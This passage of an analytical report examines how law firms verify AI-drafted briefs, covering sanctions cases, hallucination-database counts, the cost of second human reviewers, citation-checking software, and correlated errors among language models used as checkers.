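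The firm stopped using the tool to edit documents that contain case citations. This removes one source of errors, but a lawyer or another program can still introduce a mistake into a quotation late in drafting. Rechecking quotations after the last edit is a more general remedy, and software is well suited to it. Jackie Schafer, whose company Clearbrief sells citation-checking tools, told The Daily Record that a brief often contains hundreds of citations and that AI can alter a single number in one of them. A tired second reviewer may miss a changed digit that a text comparison would highlight.

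When lawyers copy text from one document to another, they copy its errors too. In *Lexos*, the associate drafted much of the second faulty brief and stated under penalty of perjury that he had not used AI for his sections. But the brief also contained two paragraphs from Seth's ChatGPT-assisted work, with false quotations from three cases. A reviewer who checked only the associate's sections would have found nothing wrong. Errors can also go unnoticed when a firm reuses a passage from an old brief that everyone assumes somebody has already checked.

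### Opponents and judges as second reviewers

In four of these cases, the other side was the first to find errors. Overstock gave the Kansas court a table of Lexos's false and misleading citations. The opponents in *Leiske* found the original errors and then those that remained in the correction. Boies Schiller Flexner alerted Sullivan & Cromwell, and the Bansens first raised the problem in *Del Biaggio*. Opponents are in some ways ideal checkers because they know the case and do not trust the person who wrote the brief.

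Opposing lawyers are also an unreliable safeguard. In *Del Biaggio*, they identified only some of the misstatements. In *IBSpot*, a 2025 case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places in a motion where its two lawyers had cited authorities that did not support the point or came from the wrong jurisdiction, or had quoted inaccurately. The judge then waited to see whether the other side would also use false citations. It did not, but it flagged only one nonexistent quotation.

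The opponents may have noticed more than one in eight of the errors and decided that some were not worth raising. The one-in-eight figure also combines errors that were not equally hard to find. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) describes all eight as hallucinated citations, but some were real authorities used badly. Such errors take the most reading to find, and an opponent with a response to write may not do that reading for every case.

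Opposing lawyers sometimes miss the errors too. ABA Journal describes an appeal in which the other side apparently learned of the fabricated citations only when the court demanded an explanation. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's citations, which did not exist. The judge objected to being left as the "last line of defense". Courts are therefore starting to expect lawyers to check both sides' authorities, which could eventually produce a second check outside the first firm's control.

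That check would still come after filing, when the drafter's reputation and the client's case may already have suffered. It can also come too late for other reasons. In its motion, Sullivan & Cromwell asked partly for an order without the court first hearing the other side. In *Lexos*, the judge did not learn of Overstock's complaint for several months because the docket entry did not indicate it.

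### What the number of cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known database of court decisions about AI-generated errors. It held 2,334 cases when *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiled him on November 23, 2026. Six weeks earlier it held 2,184, of which 1,492 (68%) were in the United States, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill (2026). The American share is high partly because US court records are easier to search.

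Hicks writes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, so lawyers account for a minority. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that 83% of the Canadian decisions in a separate review involved people without lawyers, up from 78% in March. At most 17% could therefore involve only lawyers, but the proportion may be quite different in other countries. Cases in which an error passed several lawyers are an even smaller group, and the headline total does not separate them from cases with one lawyer.

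Charlotin's count has been falling. He recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. The fourth-quarter figure may grow as more decisions come to light. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. It could also reflect more careful lawyers, or judges who no longer think a false citation deserves a written decision. In Canada the count is still rising, from 104 decisions in all of 2025 to 146 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

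None of these numbers is a failure rate. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court filings. It includes an error only if everyone who reviewed the document missed it, someone later noticed it, and a judge wrote about it. It therefore omits invented cases that a second reviewer caught and deleted before filing. The records also do not show how many AI-assisted briefs contained no errors.

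The same gap makes it impossible to tell from the cases whether two reviewers are better than one. Suppose single reviewers check 1,000 briefs that each contain an AI error and miss 20% of the errors, while pairs check 10,000 such briefs and miss 4%. The courts would then receive 200 faulty briefs from single reviewers and 400 from pairs. A count of the court cases would show twice as many failures among the pairs, even though each pair was one-fifth as likely to miss an error. These figures are invented, but large firms probably give important briefs to several lawyers more often than solo practitioners can, so real case counts could be distorted in the same way.

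These cases clearly document only one error that a second lawyer caught before filing, an incomplete citation that Cooper noticed, and nothing in the order suggests that AI caused it. The catch became public only because Cooper had to explain why he later missed much worse errors. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc* (Choe-Groves), a lawyer told a Delaware federal court about errors from his own use of AI, but only after the brief had been filed. The small number of recorded catches should not count against second reviewers, since lawyers have no reason to tell a court about an error that never reached it.

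Law firms could fill the gap with their own records. If two reviewers check the same draft separately, their lists of errors give a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose the first finds 40 errors and the second finds 35, including 28 of the first reviewer's 40, or 70%. If the second reviewer is equally good at finding all the errors, her 35 are also about 70% of the total, which makes the total about 50. Together they found 47, so about three remain. The true number would be higher if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Even so, other lawyers would learn more about the value of a second reviewer from a firm that published such figures than from many more sanctions orders.

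## What the second check costs and what can replace it

If a firm recorded how many errors its second reviewers catch, it could also work out the cost of each catch. Most of the cost is the reviewer's time. In the deportation example, the second reviewer spends three hours checking 30 authorities, which costs $1,200 at an assumed $400 an hour. AI Lawyer's *Small-Firm Legal Operations Report 2026* cites an average rate of $349 an hour, and Thomson Reuters' *From billable hours to strategic outcomes* reports that standard rates at the 100 top-earning US firms passed $1,000 an hour in 2025.

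Those are the rates clients pay. A check costs the firm less if the reviewer would otherwise be idle, but about as much if it displaces work the firm could have billed. It also takes attention from other tasks. A firm that files ten such motions a week would need 30 hours of second checking, some of which the reviewer could have spent looking for controlling decisions that the motions leave out.

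A three-hour delay can be a serious problem on the day a motion is due, though it hardly matters for a contract that closes next month. False alarms add to both the delay and the bill. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct citations, as in the earlier probability examples, the second reviewer will question on average about 1.4 correct citations that the first approved. If the two lawyers spend ten minutes together on each, the check costs about $190 more.

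The client pays for the second check under hourly billing, and the firm pays under a fixed fee. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that poorly verified AI work has a hidden cost because judges, clients and colleagues have to find and correct the errors. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a trend in court rulings towards expecting every party to check every citation from the other side. For a 30-authority brief, this would cost the opponent another $1,200. Because a second check before filing partly benefits people who don't pay for it, firms may do less checking than would be best for everyone.

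### Time saved and time spent checking

Most figures on the time AI saves come from surveys by companies that sell to lawyers. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) describes a survey by the software company 8am. Among legal professionals who used generative AI, 38% said it saved them one to five hours a week, 14% said six to ten hours and 9% said more. In Wolters Kluwer's *Legal AI adoption* (2026), 62% of respondents reported saving 6–20% of their time, or roughly two to eight hours of a 40-hour week. It is unclear whether respondents subtracted the time they spent checking. A lawyer who saves three hours a week would use all of that time to second-check one colleague's 30-authority motion.

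In the trial behind *AI-Powered Lawyering*, researchers randomly assigned law students to do six legal tasks with a legal research tool, with OpenAI's o1-preview model or without AI. According to Michigan Law (2025), students worked substantially faster with either tool, and AI considerably improved the quality of their work on four of the six tasks. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, one of the researchers concedes that correcting AI-assisted work has often taken longer than doing the work directly, particularly for highly skilled lawyers, but argues that the evidence is beginning to favour AI.

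The measured time saving depends on whose time a study counts. In the debt-case trial described earlier, students who checked the AI's recommendations themselves still finished 26% faster. The Home Office's saving of 23 minutes per asylum transcript counts only the decision-makers' time. Specialists had already read every summary, and including their reading time would reduce the saving.

Nobody appears to have timed how long lawyers spend verifying AI output, so the evidence is mostly opinion. In a survey of 850 senior legal professionals, reported in Morae's *Only 33% of Legal Professionals Trust the Results of AI-Assisted Legal Work* (2026), 67% were concerned that the cost of human checking might outweigh AI's benefits. Global Legal Post's *Majority of legal professionals say AI verification costs outweigh AI benefits* reports this concern as a belief that the cost already does. Morae,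 which sells legal services and technology, also found that 48% say people always or often make material changes to AI output before using it. In another study, covered by ABA Journal's *Nearly half of in-house legal professionals report internal conflict because of AI*, two-thirds said they had needed to override or correct AI-generated legal information. Checking evidently finds plenty to fix, but neither survey measured how many hours it takes.

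Prices are easier to find for document review. ComplexDiscovery's *A Complete Analysis of the Winter 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (2026) collected estimates from 53 people, nearly all in the United States. The most common range for human review was $0.50–$1.00 a document, while AI-assisted review often cost $0.11–$0.50. About a third of respondents did not know the per-document price of human review. More respondents knew hourly rates. ComplexDiscovery's *The Pricing Pulse* (2026) reports that the most common range for lawyers reviewing remotely was $25–$40 an hour.

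At those hourly rates, the human team's 1,123 hours in the Redgrave disclosure study would cost about $28,000–$45,000. The lawyer who directed the AI spent 18 hours, which would cost $7,200 at $400 an hour, and AI review of all 45,004 documents at $0.11–$0.50 each would add about $5,000–$22,500. AI review is probably cheaper, but the percentage saved in money is much smaller than the percentage saved in hours. The law firm Finnegan reports that vendors have started including AI review in their standard prices, so the cost gap may be growing. But buyers may also have to pay for human review of documents the software cannot process. In the ComplexDiscovery survey, 19% of respondents said such documents go to human reviewers at standard rates, and 40% did not know how their contracts handled them.

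### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that checking can consume what AI saves. On this view, any gain in efficiency creates a correspondingly greater need to verify the output by hand, so the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible. Austin (2026), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, a blog post about the article, gives the idea as a formula:

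Net value of AI = efficiency gains − verification costs

Yuvaraj reasons that AI models do not understand whether a statement is true and usually do not reveal how they reached it. Lawyers must stand by everything they produce, so they have to check all of it. In a newspaper commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he adds that mistakes do clients more harm as lawyers come to trust AI more. He calls the paradox a hypothesis. Magesh and colleagues had described a similar dilemma in 2024, in which lawyers could either check every proposition by hand and lose much of the promised efficiency, or use the tools without knowing their risks.

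Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) replies that lawyers have always had to verify the work of juniors, experts and partners, so AI did not create this work. It objects that Yuvaraj has no measurements of how lawyers spend their time, and argues that editing a mediocre draft is faster than starting from nothing, even with verification. A practitioner answered in the comments that AI creates a new kind of work, because a lawyer can spend a long time looking for an invented case before concluding that it does not exist, and also has to look for what the AI left out.

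Much of this dispute depends on what the AI-assisted work is compared with. Suppose a lawyer would take 12 hours to research and write the deportation motion by hand, including reading the cases. With AI, she spends three hours directing and editing the draft and three hours checking it, which saves six hours. A colleague's second check takes another three hours, which halves the saving. But if the firm would also have had a colleague check the handwritten motion, AI still saves six hours. If the motion would have taken only six hours by hand, the first check alone would use up the saving.

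The paradox's weakest claim is that verification grows in step with efficiency. Checking 30 authorities takes about three hours whether the AI saved two hours of drafting or nine. The paradox is therefore more convincing for short, heavily cited documents than for long ones with few sources. Law Journal Newsletters (2026), which is sympathetic to Yuvaraj, similarly distinguishes low-stakes tasks, where checking is light, from core legal work, where it is heavy. Above the Law accepts the paradox for law in general, arguing that the consequences of an error are too serious for lawyers to skip a thorough check.

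### What it costs to avoid one error

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI tool gets 1% of authorities wrong and each reviewer misses 20% of errors. A motion with 30 authorities then contains 0.3 errors on average. The first reviewer leaves 0.06 errors per motion, and an independent second reviewer catches 80% of those, or 0.048. If the second check costs $1,200, the firm spends $25,000 for each error the second reviewer catches.

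The first check is much better value. It also costs $1,200, but removes 0.24 errors, or one for every $5,000.

For any single authority, let *c* be the cost of checking it, *e* the chance that it is wrong, *m* each reviewer's miss rate and *r* the correlation between their misses. Subtracting the share of errors that both reviewers miss from the share that the first misses gives the second reviewer's contribution, and the cost per error avoided is:

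c / [e · m(1 − m)(1 − r)]

Here *c* is $40, the price of six minutes. The table shows how the result changes.

| AI error rate | Correlation between misses | Errors the second check removes per motion | Cost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.048 | $25,000 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.024 | $50,000 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.24 | $5,000 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.12 | $10,000 |

At the 6.57% error rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1's citations, the cost would be about $3,800 if the two reviewers' misses were independent. But six minutes may be too little time to judge whether a long opinion supports an argument. If each authority takes 20 minutes, every figure in the table more than triples. The argument for a second check is therefore strongest when the tool makes many errors and reviewers can check each authority quickly.

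### The price of failure

National Law Review describes a bankruptcy case, *In re Jackson Hospital & Clinic*, in which a lawyer at a large firm filed several documents with fabricated quotations and misrepresented cases. After losing the motion, she filed a request for reconsideration with even more invented citations. The court revoked her permission to appear in the case, and her firm paid over $55,000 towards the other side's legal fees.

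Most errors that get past the first reviewer cost less than $55,000, because nobody notices them or the court imposes a smaller penalty. If a second check costs $25,000 per error avoided, it pays for itself only if at least 45% of the errors it stops would have led to a $55,000 loss. At $5,000 per error avoided, the threshold is 9%. Both percentages make the second check look more worthwhile than it is, because the $55,000 loss followed several faulty filings and a failure to stop after the first warning.

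In *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a New York federal court entered a default judgment against a lawyer's client, ending the case, because the lawyer kept citing false cases despite repeated warnings, even in his response when the court demanded an explanation. Missing one false citation is very unlikely to have that result. But a 1% chance of losing a $5 million claim is an expected loss of $50,000, twice the cost of avoiding an error in the basic example.

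Other losses are harder to price. A federal prosecutor with 30 years' experience resigned in March 2026 over an AI-drafted brief, according to National Law Review. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that in *LNU v. Blanche*, an appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers whose briefs cited nonexistent cases. In the deportation example, the client could lose the right to stay in the country, so comparing the $1,200 only with the firm's likely fine would leave out the main reason to check.

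*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still verify AI-drafted briefs because failing to check costs more than checking. That may explain the first check, but it explains a second less well, because the second costs as much and removes only a fifth as many errors in the basic example.

### Checking only the riskiest items twice

In the Morae survey, 41% of respondents said they check all AI output and 48% said they check sensitive output. Varying checks by sensitivity fits the American Bar Association's advice to match the amount of checking to the task. A firm can also vary checks within a document. If the argument depends on six of the 30 authorities, a second check of those six takes 36 minutes and costs $240.

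Checking six authorities chosen at random would reduce the bill, but the number of errors caught would fall in the same proportion, so each error avoided would still cost $25,000. Tiers lower the cost per error only if the firm can tell where errors are more likely. If six authorities account for 60% of the expected errors, a second check of those six costs about $8,300 per error avoided, while a second check of the other 24 costs $50,000.

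Firms can also use tiers to prevent the most damaging errors, even if those errors are no more common than others. The only authority for halting a deportation needs a second reader more than the fourth case cited for an undisputed rule. Plausible warning signs of an error include a citation that states exactly what the drafter wanted, a case that nobody found in earlier research, and a passage that AI edited late in the day. In the Swedish mammography trial, software scored the images to pick out those that needed two readers, but a firm would need its own error records before it could trust a similar score for citations.

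Labels such as "routine motion" can put an item in too low a tier, as the Alabama prison litigation showed. A sensible rule would let any reviewer move an item up a tier but require a partner's written reason to move it down.

### Random samples and planted errors

Random samples are mainly useful for testing the first reviewer. Suppose a careless reviewer approves everything, so that 1% of the citations he approves are wrong. A second reviewer who checks 100 of them has about a 63% chance of finding at least one error, and the check takes ten hours and costs $4,000. Reviewers may also take more care if they know that a colleague could check any of their citations and that they will see the result. People in the Berlin experiments took more care when they expected individual feedback.

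A firm can read too much into a clean sample. If a second reviewer finds nothing wrong in 300 citations, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. A careful first reviewer who misses 20% of the AI's errors would leave a rate of 0.2%, and the firm would need a clean sample of about 1,500 citations to confirm that the rate is no higher than that. Checking that many would cost $60,000, as much as full second checks of 50 motions.

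A firm can measure a reviewer's miss rate faster by planting errors than by waiting for the AI to make them. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer meets about 50 real errors in 5,000 citations, which take 500 hours to check. A test with 50 planted errors among 200 sound citations would take 25 hours. If the reviewer missed ten, the best estimate of the miss rate would be 20%, with a plausible range of about 11–33%. That is precise enough to identify a reviewer who misses half of all errors, but not to rank two competent ones.

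Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes 1,300 brief excerpts in which researchers planted errors to test AI models. Most of the text comes from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was widespread, so it is unlikely to contain AI errors unknown to the researchers. Law firms could make practice tests for people in the same way. Using old briefs would also keep planted errors out of real filings, though lawyers may be more careful in a test than in real work.

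### Software as one of the checkers

A basic citation checker picks out the parts of each citation, such as the volume, the name of the law report and the page number, and looks them up in a database to show whether they lead to a case. Some tools also compare the case's name with the one in the brief. Free Law Project's public Citation Lookup page handles one citation at a time, so if a lawyer pastes in a whole paragraph, it looks up only the first, as Hicks explains. The lawyer could easily think it had checked them all. The project's service for software developers can check a whole brief.

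Princeton CITP divides citation errors into five types. A database lookup can identify two, cases that do not exist and names that do not match. Identifying the other three requires access to the opinion itself. The table adds the omission of a controlling decision.

| Error | What a basic lookup shows | What else can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Usually no match | A search of a second database |
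| Real citation with the wrong case name | A different name | Opening the case |
| False quotation | Nothing | A text search of the opinion |
| Case that a higher court overturned | Nothing | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case |
| Real case that does not support the point | Nothing | Careful reading |
| Missing controlling decision | Nothing | A new search on the legal question |

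A case may be real even if a free database returns "no match". Many fabricated citations use Westlaw's own numbers for unpublished decisions, according to PracticeSource's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases*. Real unpublished decisions have such numbers too, and the database may not contain those decisions. A lawyer then has to pay to check Westlaw or drop a citation that may be sound.

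Commercial tools vary in what they check. The Daily Record describes CiteSentinel, which flags cases and statutes that may not exist, and CiteCheck AI, which also checks whether the citation matches the case. Clearbrief shows the source beside the text, which helps a reader but does not replace one. Its founder says it cannot hallucinate because it follows fixed rules, but it can still miss errors that those rules do not cover. CiteSentinel's co-founder said that almost every lawyer he consulted wanted to use the tool on opponents' briefs but saw no need to use it on their own briefs.

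Software should usually run before either person starts reading. It checks the last citation as reliably as the first, and it leaves the reviewers more time for the opinions. If software removes half the errors in the basic example, the cost of each error avoided by the second human check doubles to $50,000. But the remaining errors are probably harder to spot. If each reviewer misses 40% of them, the second reviewer has more left to catch, and the cost falls to about $33,000.

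### AI models that make the same mistakes

A firm might ask a second AI model to read the opinions and judge whether they support the brief. This works poorly if the second model tends to make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one dataset of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

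Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. An AI checker can approve a bad citation for the same reason.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in legal questions. It tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. The models had no access to legal sources, and some of the hardest questions depended on documents that the researchers had not supplied. A checker that retrieves the actual opinion should avoid some of these shared errors.

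At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so disagreement between models is a useful signal, provided that a person then opens the source. A firm could send a second lawyer every disputed citation, plus a sample of the undisputed ones to look for errors the models share.

A person and a model may make a better pair than two models. In the earlier experiment with evidence photographs, the misses of people and models were much less correlated than those of two models. But this only works if the person does the checking themselves. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that several contractors who graded AI output for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. If two lawyers each ask a chatbot whether a case supports the argument, the log will list two people, but the firm will have only two correlated machine checks.

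### The State Farm lawyer who thought her tool checked citations

Software also fails as a second checker if nobody turns it on. *AI hallucinated case law in insurance company's filings* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that lawyers for the insurer State Farm apologised to a Los Angeles court in August 2026 for AI errors in a dispute over a house fire. Jacquelene Robinson, who worked for an outside law firm, had used a legal AI tool called Irys. LAist reports that she found seven citations to nonexistent cases across eight filings, as well as wrong case names and false quotations. She had believed that Irys was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and "performed an internal cite check". The homeowner's lawyer was the first to find the errors.

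Brinsa notes in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that Irys's current documentation describes a citation check as a separate function, and that its case search uses CourtListener, Free Law Project's database. The documentation does not show which functions Robinson had available or what she saw on screen. Still, she relied on a check that had not happened, like the lawyer in *Del Biaggio* who thought his paralegal had verified the new quotations.

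According to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the senior lawyer supervising the *Cassata* litigation had a similar misunderstanding and believed that the firm had recently obtained an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw. Firms can prevent this confusion by requiring the checking software to produce a report that lists every citation and its result, and filing it in the log with the exact version it covers. Without a report, the firm should assume that no software check took place.

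A judge ordered the State Farm lawyer to pay $999.99, one cent below the amount that would have required a notice to the State Bar of California (Capriel (2026), in *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*). That is less than the $1,200 a second check costs in the example. The fine alone gives firms little financial reason to add a reviewer, though damage to her reputation and her firm's relationship with State Farm may cost far more.

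### Where a rule requires a person

Software can replace an optional second reviewer, but the person who signs a filing must still review it. *From Process to Evidence* describes a New York court rule that requires lawyers, and people representing themselves, to carefully review AI-assisted filings and independently ensure that the filings contain no fabricated material. By signing, they certify that they did so. The rule leaves room for citation-checking software to assist with this review.

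In *LNU v. Blanche*, the appeal court said that a competent lawyer must do more than confirm that an AI's citations are real and roughly on topic. A basic lookup that finds no problems is therefore not enough to meet the court's standard. Under the New South Wales practice note, another generative AI tool cannot be the only check.

The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches is stricter. An organisation can add software as a third check but cannot count it as one of the two people.
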